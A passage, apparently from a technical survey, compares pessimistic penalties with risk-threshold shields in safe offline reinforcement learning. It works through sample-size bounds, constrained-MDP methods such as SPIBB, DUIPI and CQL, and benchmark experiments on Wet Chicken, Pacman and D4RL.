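If the observed failure rate equals the true one, the shield allows an action once the half-width is no larger than the slack. Solving Hoeffding's formula for the number of tries n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2 × slack²).

B has a slack of 0.05, so the shield admits it at 738 tries. If B's true risk were 0.09, the slack would be 0.01 and the shield would need about 18,445 tries, 25 times as many. B would still be worth 0.91, so the agent would forfeit 0.41 until the shield admitted it. At a true risk of 0.0999, the shield would need about 184 million tries.

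Observed rates also fluctuate. After 738 tries, B's observed rate is above 5 per cent about half the time, and in those cases the shield still blocks it. B needs about 1,180 tries for the shield to have a 95 per cent chance of allowing it.

With a tighter confidence interval, the shield would need fewer tries before admitting B. After five failures in 100 tries, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 11.3 per cent, so the shield would still block B, but at the same failure rate it would admit B after about 140 tries. Most of the 738 tries are therefore due to the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality. The number of tries still depends heavily on the slack. An action that fails 9 per cent of the time has a fifth of B's slack and would need about 3,500 tries, roughly 25 times as many.

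### When the unvisited action matters

If C is a poor action, neither method loses anything by avoiding it. Suppose instead that C always gives a reward of 1 and never fails. C is then the best action, but it never appears in the log, so C* is infinite and no rule can reliably avoid a loss. LCB takes B and loses 0.05, while the shielded agent takes A and loses 0.5.

If a known transition graph shows that C leads only to safe states, the shield allows C even when the dataset contains no tries of it, while LCB still assigns C the floor value.

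If the agent may experiment under the shield, it can try C and discover the reward of 1. An offline agent that applies LCB to the allowed actions, A and C, would take A and lose 0.5. Adding a shield to LCB gives a worse result here than LCB alone, because the shield removes B and the penalty rules out C.

### A bound on what the shield costs

The unvisited action C alone makes the bound on return that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove almost useless, even if no good policy uses C. A bound that ignores such pairs takes only a few lines to derive, although it is not a published theorem. It rests on these assumptions:

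- The designer fixes the shield in advance, and the shield judges each state-action pair separately.
- In every state, the shield allows at least one action.
- The agent finds the best policy that the shield allows. If it has to learn rewards from data, its own estimation errors add to the loss.

Let π* be the best safe policy, meaning the best policy that uses only pairs whose true risk is below the threshold. Let a second policy copy π* wherever the shield allows π*'s action, and take some allowed action everywhere else. The shield then allows every action this second policy takes.

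Let the two policies face the same random outcomes. Their runs are identical until π* first meets a blocked pair. If that never happens, they have the same return. If it does, their returns differ by at most R, the range between the highest and the lowest possible return. The best policy under the shield is at least as good as the second policy, so

loss ≤ R × Pr(π* meets a blocked pair).

In the example, π* always takes B, which the shield blocks, so the probability and the bound are both 1. The actual loss is 0.45. If the choice between A, B and C came up in only 2 per cent of runs, the bound would be 0.02 and the actual loss 0.009.

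Single-policy coverage controls this probability. Let C* now compare the data with the best safe policy, and let n₀ be the number of tries that clears a pair. In a log of N records, a pair on the path of π* gets about N d*(s,a)/C* visits. The shield may therefore still block it only if its share of time d*(s,a) is below n₀C*/N. With S states and a deterministic π*, at most S such pairs exist, and together they take up less than S n₀C*/N of the discounted time. With rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

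loss ≤ S n₀C* / ((1 − γ)² N),

if we ignore random variation in the counts. Data on one good policy is therefore enough, provided that every pair it uses has some slack. Uniform coverage would also be enough, again with slack, but it is not necessary.

This bound shrinks as 1/N, faster than the usual 1/sqrt(N) for penalties, but n₀ contains 1/slack². If the slack is 0.001, n₀ is about 1.8 million, so the faster rate is of little use until the log is very large.

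This simple value of n₀ holds only if an action's risk materializes in one step. Over h steps, the errors can add up. If each step either fails or continues as planned, the worst-case risk exceeds the estimate by up to h half-widths. With a slack of 0.05 and h = 10, clearing each pair takes about 73,800 tries instead of 738. A pair that comes late in the run and has little data also raises the worst-case risk of earlier pairs, but only in proportion to the probability of reaching it. If π* enters an unvisited state in 2 per cent of runs, the slack of its earlier actions shrinks by about 0.02.

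In the multi-step case, the data must also cover what happens after an action. Data on π* is enough if following π* from each of its state-action pairs keeps the risk far enough below the threshold. If π* takes risks that are acceptable only because the agent could act more safely afterwards, the data must also cover that safer behavior.

### Gradual and sudden losses

The penalty bound limits LCB's loss to twice the penalty on the best action, and this limit shrinks a little with every new record of that action. Under a threshold shield, the loss doesn't change until the shield admits the action. The table shows what happens as tries of B accumulate at a constant failure rate of 5 per cent.

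| Tries of B | LCB's largest possible loss relative to B | Upper bound on B's risk | Loss, threshold shield | Loss, shield with a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.354 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.186 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 0.118 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 800 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |

The LCB column holds whatever the other actions' rewards are. With A's reward at 0.5, LCB chooses B in every row and loses nothing. If A's reward were 0.9, LCB would choose A at 100 tries, because A's lower bound of 0.857 is above B's 0.814, but it would lose only 0.05. When two actions' rewards are hard to tell apart, choosing the wrong one loses little. A risk threshold offers no such protection, because it can be hard to tell whether B's risk is 9 or 11 per cent even though B's reward is almost twice A's.

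The last column shows that the jump comes from the threshold, not from shielding itself. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues lets the agent randomize as long as the average worst-case risk stays within its budget. With a budget of 0.1 and 100 tries of B, the agent may take B with any probability p that satisfies 0.186p + 0.043(1 − p) ≤ 0.1. The largest such p is 0.40, which gives a loss of 0.27. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call an earlier interval-MDP shield overly conservative. That shield extends the set of allowed actions in each state step by step, so it either admits an action or excludes it.

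### What the shield provides in return

These losses come with a guarantee that LCB does not give. Whenever the shield's intervals contain the true failure rates, every action it allows is within the risk limit. LCB would have chosen B even if B had failed in 40 of the 100 tries, four times the permitted rate, because B's score would have been 0.6 − 0.136 = 0.464, still above A's 0.457. The shield would have blocked B in that case, however high its reward.

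A designer can try to build safety into the reward by subtracting 4 for each failure. If B fails at rate f, its mean reward is then 1 − 5f, which equals A's at f = 0.1. This penalty enforces the limit only because A's reward is 0.5. If A's reward were 0.3, B would be the better action at any failure rate below 0.14.

The charge also makes LCB more cautious. Rewards now range from −4 to 1, so the Hoeffding penalties are five times as large. B scores 0.07 and A scores 0.29, so LCB chooses A. The dataset would need about 214 tries of B for LCB to switch. LCB was so much less cautious than the shield in the original example partly because, under the original reward, a failure was no worse than an hour without pay.

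Lagrangian methods also penalize violations, adjusting the penalty during training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that these methods often work well in practice, but object that they cannot provide a proof of safety at every moment, whereas a shield covers both training and use.

### Pessimism about reward and cost together

*Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization* (Amani and Yang, 2021) combines a penalty on rewards with a restriction on actions. Each state-action pair has an unknown cost between 0 and 1, such as the probability of moving to an unsafe state. A policy is safe if its expected cost is at most τ in every state and at every step. The method needs a known safe policy π⁰ with known costs below τ, such as a company's current practice.

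Their algorithm works backwards like pessimistic value iteration. In each state, it does the following:

1. Compute an upper confidence bound on the cost of every action.
2. Find all probability distributions over actions whose average upper bound is at most τ, and add the choice that π⁰ would make.
3. Subtract a confidence penalty from the estimated value of every action.
4. Choose the distribution from line 2 with the highest penalized value.

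In the example, suppose A is the known safe policy, with a known cost of 0, which the proof uses instead of A's upper bound. If the agent takes B with probability p, the limit requires 0.186p ≤ 0.1, so p can be at most 0.54. At that value, the loss is 0.21 instead of 0.45. The limit would also permit C with a probability of 10 per cent, but the agent never picks C because it has the floor value.

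Mixing needs slack only in the known safe policy, so it also helps when the best action has none. Suppose B's true risk is exactly 0.1. A threshold shield would almost never allow B, however long the log. With 10,000 tries and an observed failure rate of 10 per cent, the upper bound is 0.114, and the mixing agent takes B 88 per cent of the time. Its loss is about 0.05 and shrinks towards zero as data accumulates.

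Amani and Yang prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learned policy is safe and its loss is at most the larger of two sums. One is taken along the path of the best safe policy and the other along the path of π⁰. Each sum adds up α_h times the expected uncertainty over all steps, where the uncertainty of a pair is the larger of its reward and cost half-widths, and

α_h = 2 + 2H / (τ − the highest cost of π⁰ at step h).

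This factor reflects how much the agent has to mix the best safe policy with π⁰. The best safe policy has a true cost of at most τ, but its upper bound can be as high as τ + 2B, where B is now the average half-width of the cost. If π⁰ has slack s, the agent can give the best safe policy a share of at least s/(s + 2B). The remaining share is at most 2B/s, and a run can lose at most H, which gives the term 2H/s.

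Jin and colleagues' bound, for the setting without safety constraints, has a factor of 2 where Amani and Yang's bounds have α_h. Amani and Yang say the bounds otherwise nearly match, but α_h can be very large. In the example it is 22, which makes the bound about 3, although no policy can lose more than 1. In their simulated pendulum task, with H = 100 and τ = 0.01, α_h is at least 20,002.

The theorem makes no assumption about coverage, but the bound is small only if the data cover both the best safe policy and π⁰. Amani and Yang derive a rate in terms of the number of runs for the linear case, where they assume that the behaviour policy explores every direction of the feature space, which is a form of uniform coverage.

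Their definition of safety applies the limit τ in every state but averages risk over the agent's own random choices. With τ = 0.1, a policy may, one time in ten, take an action that is certain to fail. As with a threshold shield, the limit does not cap the total risk of a run.

### Limits on average cost

Most theory on safe offline learning uses a weaker requirement. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximizes its expected return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) contrasts such limits with state-wise constraints, which each state either satisfies or violates. The difference matters when some states are riskier than others. Suppose half the runs start in a state where the policy never fails and half in a state where it fails 20 per cent of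 the time. The average failure rate is 10 per cent, which meets a 10 per cent limit, although every run from the second state carries twice that risk.

The standard approach is a primal-dual method, which looks for a policy that maximizes reward minus a weight times cost. It then raises the weight if the policy's estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. It repeats these two steps until neither the policy nor the weight changes much.

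*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) describes a problem this creates with a fixed dataset. To adjust the Lagrange multiplier, the method has to estimate the cost of each intermediate policy. The data may not cover those policies even if it covers the final one, so single-policy coverage is not enough. Ko and colleagues list *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) among the methods that need coverage of all policies for this reason.

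*Safe and Efficient* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) argues that full coverage is an especially bad assumption when safety matters. The behaviour policy would have had to visit every dangerous state-action pair, which a safe data collector tries to avoid.

One solution is to make the cost estimates pessimistic too. *Offline Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Pessimistic Dual Value Iteration* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds a confidence penalty to every estimated cost, so policies that rely on poorly covered state-action pairs get high cost estimates. Up to constants, the loss and the violation are then each at most an optimization error plus the uncertainty along the best policy's path. With good data on that path, both shrink like 1/sqrt(N), where N is the number of recorded runs.

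Another method searches over occupancies directly instead of evaluating one policy after another. In *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) consider only policies whose occupancy of each state-action pair is at most ψ times the pair's share of the data. In the three-action example, B makes up 100 of 1,100 records. With ψ = 5, the agent may take B at most about 45 per cent of the time, and it can take B every time only if ψ is at least 11. An unvisited pair must have zero occupancy whatever its reward, so this restriction is closer to a shield than to a penalty.

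The right value of ψ is C*, which the learner doesn't know, so Chen and colleagues start with a small ψ and double it. Raising ψ strictly improves the best attainable return until ψ reaches C*, and doesn't improve it after that. They stop when the learned policy passes a safety check and its estimated return no longer improves. With high probability, ψ is then at most 4C*. They assume that C* is finite, while Ko and colleagues instead assume that the learner knows an upper bound on C*.

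Later work extends single-policy guarantees to larger problems. Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, reduce the number of samples a computationally efficient method needs from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε², and extend the method to constrained problems. At ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 times fewer samples, ignoring constants. Ko and colleagues obtain the 1/ε² rate for general function classes, but the classes must contain the value functions of all candidate policies. Without constraints, their guarantee holds relative to any policy that the data covers well, but with constraints it holds only relative to the optimal policy.

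### Violations and the role of slack

Only some of these methods err on the side of safety. Chen and colleagues tighten the limit by a small margin before they optimize, and their policy then meets the original limit with high probability. Zhang and colleagues loosen the limit by an amount of order 1/sqrt(n), where n is the number of records, so that small estimation errors don't rule out the best safe policy. Their learned policy can therefore exceed the original limit, although the excess shrinks like 1/sqrt(n).

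The constants in that guarantee are large. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, a cap of 2 on the ratio between occupancy and data, and 10,000 candidates in each of the two function classes, the statistical part of the bound on the violation doesn't fall to 0.1 until the dataset has about 64 million records. The method of Zhang and colleagues also picks an action uniformly at random in states where the learned occupancy is zero, which is risky if the agent reaches such a state.

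*COptiDICE* (2022) shows in experiments that a policy trained with a limit on the plain cost estimate can severely violate the cost limit in the real environment. The method therefore limits a pessimistic upper bound on the cost instead.

Tightening the limit works only if some policy is comfortably below it, a requirement called Slater's condition. The policy's margin below the limit, φ, is called the slack, and it determines how much return the agent could lose from tightening. Suppose returns and costs both lie between 0 and 1, and the designer tightens the limit by x. The agent can meet the new limit by switching to the policy with slack φ in a fraction x/φ of its runs, so its average return falls by at most x/φ. With φ = 0.05, tightening the limit by 0.01 reduces average return by at most 0.2.

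The slack also affects the amount of data. The sample size of Chen and colleagues is of the order

(S + I) C* / (φ² (1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

where I is the number of constraints, up to logarithms. Going from φ = 0.1 to φ = 0.01 takes 100 times as much data, the same dependence on slack as for a threshold shield. The difference lies in who needs the slack. A threshold shield needs it at every pair that the best safe policy uses, while here some other policy can provide it and the best safe policy may sit exactly at the limit. If the records come from one long run, the requirement also grows with the square of the mixing time, which is roughly how long the process takes to forget where it started.

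Chen and colleagues prove that, without slack, no learning method can guarantee zero violation from a finite log. For any method, there is a decision process with one constraint and a bounded C* in which the expected violation is at least of order sqrt(S C*/((1 − γ)³N)), capped at the largest possible violation.

| Method | Where the limit applies | Slack | Violation, with high probability |
|---|---|---|---|
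| Amani and Yang | Every state and step | A known policy is below the limit in every state | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Average over runs | A geometric version of Slater's condition | Shrinks with data on the best policy |
| Chen and colleagues | Average over runs | Some covered policy is below the limit by a known φ | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average over runs | The method loosens the limit | Of order 1/sqrt(n) |
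| Ko and colleagues | Average over runs | Some policy is below the limit by φ | Of order C*/sqrt(n) |

The geometric condition of Wu and colleagues concerns the angle at which the set of achievable costs meets the set of permitted costs. They use the constant 2/sin(γ_max), where γ_max is an upper bound on this angle. The constant is 2 at 90 degrees but about 115 at 179 degrees, when the two sets barely overlap and a small error in the costs can greatly change the best permitted policy.

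A method that must also guarantee safety sometimes needs data that covers more than the best policy. Chen and colleagues assume that the policy with slack is within the quota, so the data has to cover that policy as well as the best one. *LexiSafe* (2026), which learns a safe policy first and then improves its reward, has a separate coverage coefficient for each stage. The required sample size depends on the larger of the two, after weighting by the maximum cost and reward, so extensive data on high-reward behaviour can't make up for a lack of data on safe behaviour. If the safe policy is the behaviour policy, the safety bound no longer depends on the coverage coefficient, because that policy generated the log.

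## Experiments on small models whose true probabilities are known

Researchers who define a decision process themselves know all its probabilities, although the learner sees only sampled records. They can therefore compute the best policy, the safest policy and the exact value of any learned policy, and measure how much return a cautious method gives up.

A common benchmark is Wet Chicken, in which a boat drifts on a river divided into a grid of 25 positions. The reward grows as the boat nears a waterfall, but a boat that goes over the edge has to start again. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, calculate that the best policy is worth 43.1 and random paddling 20.7. A hand-written policy that heads for the middle of the river, with 10 per cent random moves, is worth 29.8. A method that learns from this policy's records and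 reaches 35 would close 39 per cent of the gap between the hand-written policy and the best one.

Researchers can also draw thousands of datasets from a known model. They usually report a method's average return over all datasets and over the worst 1 per cent.

### Copying the behaviour policy where data is thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced SPIBB, which neither penalizes nor blocks a rarely recorded action. It needs the behaviour policy and a minimum count m:

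1. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than m records.
2. Take each marked action exactly as often as the behaviour policy does.
3. Give the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
4. Re-estimate the values under the new policy, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the foreman's log contains 50 slow hours, 40 medium and 10 fast, and m is 20. The learned policy still runs the machine fast 10 per cent of the time and spends the other 90 per cent on either slow or medium. SPIBB can't change the 10 per cent share, whether fast running is the best choice or ruinous. Laroche and colleagues also test a variant that may take marked actions less often than the behaviour policy, but not more often. This variant has no guarantee, but it was safer and earned more in most of their experiments.

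SPIBB's guarantee compares the new policy with the behaviour policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse by at most

(4V_max/(1 − γ)) × sqrt( (2/m) × ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ ) ),

minus the improvement measured in the estimated model. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible absolute value. To limit the first term to 8 on Wet Chicken, Scholl and colleagues calculate that m must be 1,832,114. (With their stated δ of 0.05, the formula gives about 2.07 million.) In experiments, m is usually between 3 and 20, so the theorem says almost nothing about the policies tested.

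Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, also note that researchers set m by hand because the counts required by theory are too large. The paper's method needs less data because it pools the records of state-action pairs known to share the same probabilities, such as icy squares with the same chance of slipping.

Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with other methods on a 5-by-5 grid with a goal in one corner. The behaviour policy had an expected return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Planning without pessimism improved the average return but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because some actions had been recorded only once or twice and happened to turn out well.

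Too much pessimism also failed. A planner that assumed the worst model consistent with the data stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were most plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. Another method subtracted κ/sqrt(N(s,a)) from each reward. With κ at 0.003, it had one of the two best average returns, though it failed badly on some small datasets. With κ at 0.004 or more, it stayed in the middle, and at 0.002 or less it behaved as if there were no penalty.

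SPIBB did worst when the behaviour policy was poor. On randomly generated processes with a nearly random behaviour policy, it was too cautious with small datasets. The reward penalty and planning without pessimism both earned more on average there, and were also safer.

### Penalties compared with restrictions

DUIPI (diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration) estimates the variance of each action-value by tracing how errors in the estimated probabilities and rewards carry over from later steps to earlier ones. It then subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each estimate, so actions with uncertain values score lower.

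Scholl and colleagues found that DUIPI, a penalty method, still sometimes chose unvisited actions because of the way it estimates their transition probabilities. They improved its results considerably by making it avoid unvisited actions wherever possible, in effect adding a block to the penalty.

Another experiment compared methods that penalize values with methods that, like SPIBB, restrict how far the new policy may depart from the behaviour policy. Over 10,000 datasets per benchmark, the penalty methods generally had the higher average return, while the restricting methods generally did better in the worst 1 per cent, especially with little data. This supports caution about changing a working policy, but it is only indirect evidence about shields. Shields restrict actions according to risk, and may block an action that the behaviour policy routinely takes.

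In another Wet Chicken test, Scholl and colleagues set DUIPI's penalty so that its bound should hold in 99 per cent of runs. The behaviour policy had a value of 29.5. With up to 50,000 recorded steps, DUIPI reproduced that policy without its random moves. Its worst 1 per cent of runs averaged 29.7, compared with 37.7 when it had 500,000 steps. The process has only 125 state-action pairs, so DUIPI needed thousands of records per pair on average to give a useful guarantee.

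### Adding a shield to SPIBB and DUIPI

Galesloot and colleagues ran both methods with and without the robust shield they compute from the dataset. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times, so the figure for the worst 1 per cent is the average of the ten worst runs.

| Benchmark | States | What the agent must avoid | Risk threshold θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | Five traps | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | The waterfall | 0.2 |
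| Frozen Lake | 64 | Holes in the ice | 0.2 |
| Pacman | 117,649 | Two ghosts | 0.01 |

With small datasets, the shielded versions generally had higher returns, both on average and in the worst 1 per cent, where the gain was usually larger. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded versions reached similar returns, but the shielded ones tended to reach them with fewer records. The effect was strongest on Pacman, where the average return of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all the unshielded runs at every dataset size.

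Part of this advantage comes from the shield being given the unsafe states and the transition graph, while plain SPIBB and DUIPI have to learn from the records what is dangerous. Testing a shield computed from the graph alone, with no visit counts, would show how much the data adds, but Galesloot and colleagues don't report such a test.

The choice of behaviour policy also favours the shield. SPIBB assumes that the behaviour policy is safe to copy, but in three of the four benchmarks that policy chooses at random half the time. On Frozen Lake, it otherwise goes down or right with equal probability, so it moves down or right 75 per cent of the time, regardless of where the holes are. Plain SPIBB copies these moves where data is scarce. The results therefore show that a shield helps when the behaviour policy is dangerous, but provide less evidence about improving a policy that is already safe.

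The shield's caution also had a drawback in Frozen Lake. With small datasets, the shielded policies earned returns just above zero because they avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. The unshielded policies also failed to reach it and sometimes fell into holes. The shield can use the graph to identify moves that can end in a hole, but the learner still needs data to find a good route. With more data, the shielded policies earned higher returns than the unshielded ones because they took fewer risks.

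The safety rule in this experiment requires the agent to reach the goal without first entering a hole, so a policy that never reaches the goal breaks it. The shield still allows such a policy because it only checks that each action leaves the agent able to satisfy the rule, and this can remain true forever even if the agent never reaches the goal.

Galesloot and colleagues judge safety by return. Only unsafe states have negative rewards, so a negative return proves that a policy sometimes reaches one, but a policy with a positive return may reach them too. For example, if the goal were worth 1 and a hole −1, a policy that fell into a hole in 30 per cent of runs and otherwise reached the goal would have an average return of 0.4, ignoring discounting, even though its risk is above the 20 per cent threshold. The exact risk of each policy would have been a better measure, and it can be computed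 because the true models are known.

On the random MDPs, the shielded policies started slightly below zero. Each action can lead to four states, so if these are drawn evenly, about 35 per cent of actions can lead directly into one of the five traps. Galesloot and colleagues say a completely safe policy may not exist in this benchmark.

### Why more data can make a shielded policy worse

In some benchmarks, the behaviour policy without its blocked actions earned less reward as the dataset grew. More data narrows the intervals, so the shield allows more actions at the same θ.

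Suppose the behaviour policy chooses equally often between an action with a 2 per cent risk, which the shield already allows, and one with a 15 per cent risk. With a threshold of θ = 0.2 and 100 records of the riskier action, the upper bound on its risk is about 29 per cent, so the shield blocks it and the policy's risk is 2 per cent. With 1,000 records, the bound falls to about 19 per cent, so the shield allows the action and the policy's risk rises to 8.5 per cent.

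With 1,000 records, a learner can choose the better action, but the shielded behaviour policy goes back to acting as it would without the shield. Galesloot and colleagues chose thresholds that work well for small datasets and used them for all sizes. A lower threshold would prevent this decline, but it would block more actions when there is little data.

### Shields built from equal samples of every pair

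Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a simulator to collect the same number of samples for every state-action pair, from 10 to 20,000. They tested two variants of each of three environments:

- In media streaming, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty. One variant limits how often it can use the fast refill, while in the other the fast refill tends to raise a danger level.
- In a 15-by-15 gridworld, the agent collects rewards in coloured areas. It must avoid bombs in one variant, and in the other it must reach a medic soon after hitting one.
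- In Pacman, the agent collects coins and avoids one ghost. In the slippery variant, 10 per cent of its moves go astray.

The permitted probability of breaking the safety rule was 50 per cent in four of the six variants, 5 per cent in ordinary Pacman and 1 per cent in the medic variant. For each variant, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared a shield based on the exact probabilities, one based on the observed frequencies, and two based on intervals. They gave one interval shield the transition graph and the other only a minimum transition probability.

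On slippery Pacman, the smallest samples were not enough to build either interval shield. The intervals were so wide that even the safest policy had a worst-case risk above the permitted 50 per cent. Small risks add up over a long run, so a worst-case risk of 1 per cent per step exceeds 50 per cent in total after 69 steps. A shield built without knowledge of the graph also needs enough samples to rule out transitions that never appear in the data.

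The shield based on observed frequencies was always available but often broke the safety limit when samples were small or moderate, even while the agent earned high returns, as in Pacman. If an action has a 5 per cent risk of an accident, ten samples of it will contain no accident about 60 per cent of the time, and this shield then treats the action as risk-free.

Whenever Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could build the interval shields, the agents stayed within the limit. With few samples, the agents broke the rule much less often than permitted and earned less reward. As the samples increased, their return rose towards that of agents using the shield based on exact probabilities.

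The safety measurements are too coarse to test the strictest limits. Each setting has three training runs with 15 test episodes each. The medic variant allows violations in 1 per cent of episodes, but a policy that broke the rule in 5 per cent would still have a 10 per cent chance of completing all 45 test episodes without a violation. The evidence for safety in that variant comes mainly from the theorem.

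Wide intervals may not be the only reason for the loss of return. To keep training simple, the program gives every next state its minimum violation budget plus the same margin, up to a maximum of 1, instead of letting the agent divide the budget freely. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe this as conservative, and it may exclude some policies that the full method would allow.

### What the datasets leave untested

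The second study samples every state-action pair equally, so it can't show how its shields work with data logged from one good policy. In the study by Galesloot and colleagues, the behaviour policy's random moves also spread the data widely, and a larger dataset adds records both on and off the best policy's path. Neither study varies these two kinds of coverage separately.

Laroche and colleagues repeated their grid experiment with data from a uniformly random policy. Planning without pessimism was then safe with 100 or more recorded runs, and the reward penalty no longer improved on it. This suggests that penalties help most when the data is uneven, but changing the policy altered coverage everywhere at once.

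Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) controlled their datasets more directly in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*. They found that offline learning benefits from combining diverse data with data close to the optimal policy, but they tested only Q-learning methods, without shields.

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that performance correlates with the quality of the recorded runs and with the number of different state-action pairs. But *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) points out that such measures do not show whether the data is dense enough around the states that a good policy visits.

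Even data on a good policy can be spread too thinly. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the best first action leads to a "forest" of many rarely visited states with good outcomes. A pessimistic value method missed this action even with fairly large datasets. For example, suppose the log contains 1,000 tries of the action, each leading to a different state. Each later state-action pair then has one record and receives a large penalty. But if returns lie between 0 and 1, a confidence interval for the mean return, based on all 1,000 records, has a half-width of 0.043.

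Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating returns under the behaviour policy and changing an action only where there are enough records. A shield that judges each state-action pair by its own interval could fail in the same way if the known graph doesn't show that the later states are safe.

To test the coverage conditions directly, an experimenter could take a small model in which the best policy is also safe and sort its state-action pairs into three groups:

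- the pairs that the best policy visits
- the further pairs that the agent would need if it had to act as safely as possible after one of the best policy's actions
- all other pairs.

The experimenter would set the number of records per pair separately for each group, for instance at 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and draw the next states from the true probabilities. Five settings for each of the three groups give 125 combinations. With 1,000 datasets per combination, the experiment would need 125,000 datasets, which is close to the 100,000 repetitions Laroche and colleagues used in their tests.

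The experimenter would run a value method with a confidence penalty, a threshold shield and a shield with a violation budget on each dataset. To isolate the return lost to the shield itself, the experimenter would use the true model to find the best policy the shield allows, then compute the exact loss in return and the exact risk. Running the shields with and without the transition graph would show how much knowing the graph helps.

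In theory, the value method needs records only in the first group, and a threshold shield needs them only in the first two, provided the best policy's actions have some slack. If adding records to the third group also reduced the threshold shield's loss substantially, the shield would need broader coverage than the theory suggests. The experiment would also show whether the budget shield's actual loss depends on the worst-covered pair, as the published bound does. The experimenter could vary θ to measure how the slack affects the number of records a threshold shield needs.

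## Experiments with neural networks on benchmark datasets

With neural networks, researchers no longer derive the size of a penalty from a proof. They usually train an agent with each of a few penalty weights and keep the weight that gives the best score. They don't know the coefficient C* of their datasets or the return of the best possible policy, so they can detect harm from pessimism only when another method scores higher.

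### Conservative Q-learning on D4RL

D4RL is a collection of fixed datasets, most of them from simulated robots. It rescales returns so that random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. When Kumar and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning (CQL) on D4RL in 2020, its advantage depended on how the data had been collected. CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods on datasets from a single policy. For example, it scored 44.4 on medium-quality data from HalfCheetah, a running robot, where the best earlier method scored 45.5. It was far ahead on datasets that mixed random and expert runs, scoring 91.1 on such data from the two-legged robot Walker2d, where no other method scored above 2.7.

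Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions and ignores rewards, is a useful baseline. CQL beat it on human demonstrations with a robotic hand. But on a second dataset for one of these tasks, cloning scored 56.9, while the two versions of CQL scored about 40.

In Atari video games, CQL's lead was largest when data was scarce. With 1 per cent of the records from an earlier learning agent, CQL led on all five games and scored 14,012 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for the best alternative. With 10 per cent of the records, it scored 13,856 on Q*bert, compared with 8,624 for the best alternative, and fell behind on two games. These results are consistent with pessimism mattering most when there is little data, although five games are a small sample.

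### Penalties that are too strong

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested CQL with penalty weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 on 15 D4RL datasets. The best weight was 0.1 on five datasets, 1 on one, 10 on seven and 100 on two. A weight of 0.1 was best on all three datasets of random behaviour, and both datasets where 100 was best contained expert runs. CQL's penalty grows as the policy departs from the recorded behaviour, and a learner must depart from random behaviour to achieve anything. Since 0.1 was the lowest weight tested, an even weaker penalty might have done better on the five datasets where 0.1 was best.

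Li and colleagues ran the trained agents in the simulator to choose these weights. Someone who has only a log can't do this, so published scores probably understate the harm from a badly chosen weight. The choice is also noisy. In one test of PSPI, the practical method of Xie and colleagues, the chosen setting had an average score of 101.1 over two tuning runs but 58.8 over ten new ones.

A milder alternative is to penalize only actions outside the data's support, meaning those the dataset never contains in similar states. In the earlier bandit example, CQL with a fixed weight rarely chose the better arm, however long the log was. A support-only penalty would apply to neither arm, because both appear in the log, and with a long log the learner would choose the better one every time. Unlike a count-based penalty, however, it would not protect against an action that looks good only because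 of three lucky records.

Researchers still use CQL as a baseline. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports better results than CQL on D4RL's locomotion and maze tasks. Its method estimates uncertainty and occasionally queries an oracle, which has the optimal values, about which actions are preferable. Part of the gain may therefore come from information outside the dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how much a milder penalty achieves alone.

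### Learned safety estimates as approximate shields

Pessimism can also apply to an estimate of danger. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a network Q_C(s,a) to overestimate the probability of failure after action a in state s. They use the CQL loss with the sign of its penalty reversed, which raises the estimates for actions the policy favours and lowers them for recorded actions. Unlike the offline methods in this section, their agent collects data as it learns. At each step, it draws an action from its policy and takes it only if Q_C(s,a) is at most

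ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F),

where χ is the permitted failure probability per run and F is the share of runs that failed in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and F = 0.04, the threshold is 0.0006. If an action fails the test, the agent draws again. If none of 100 draws passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

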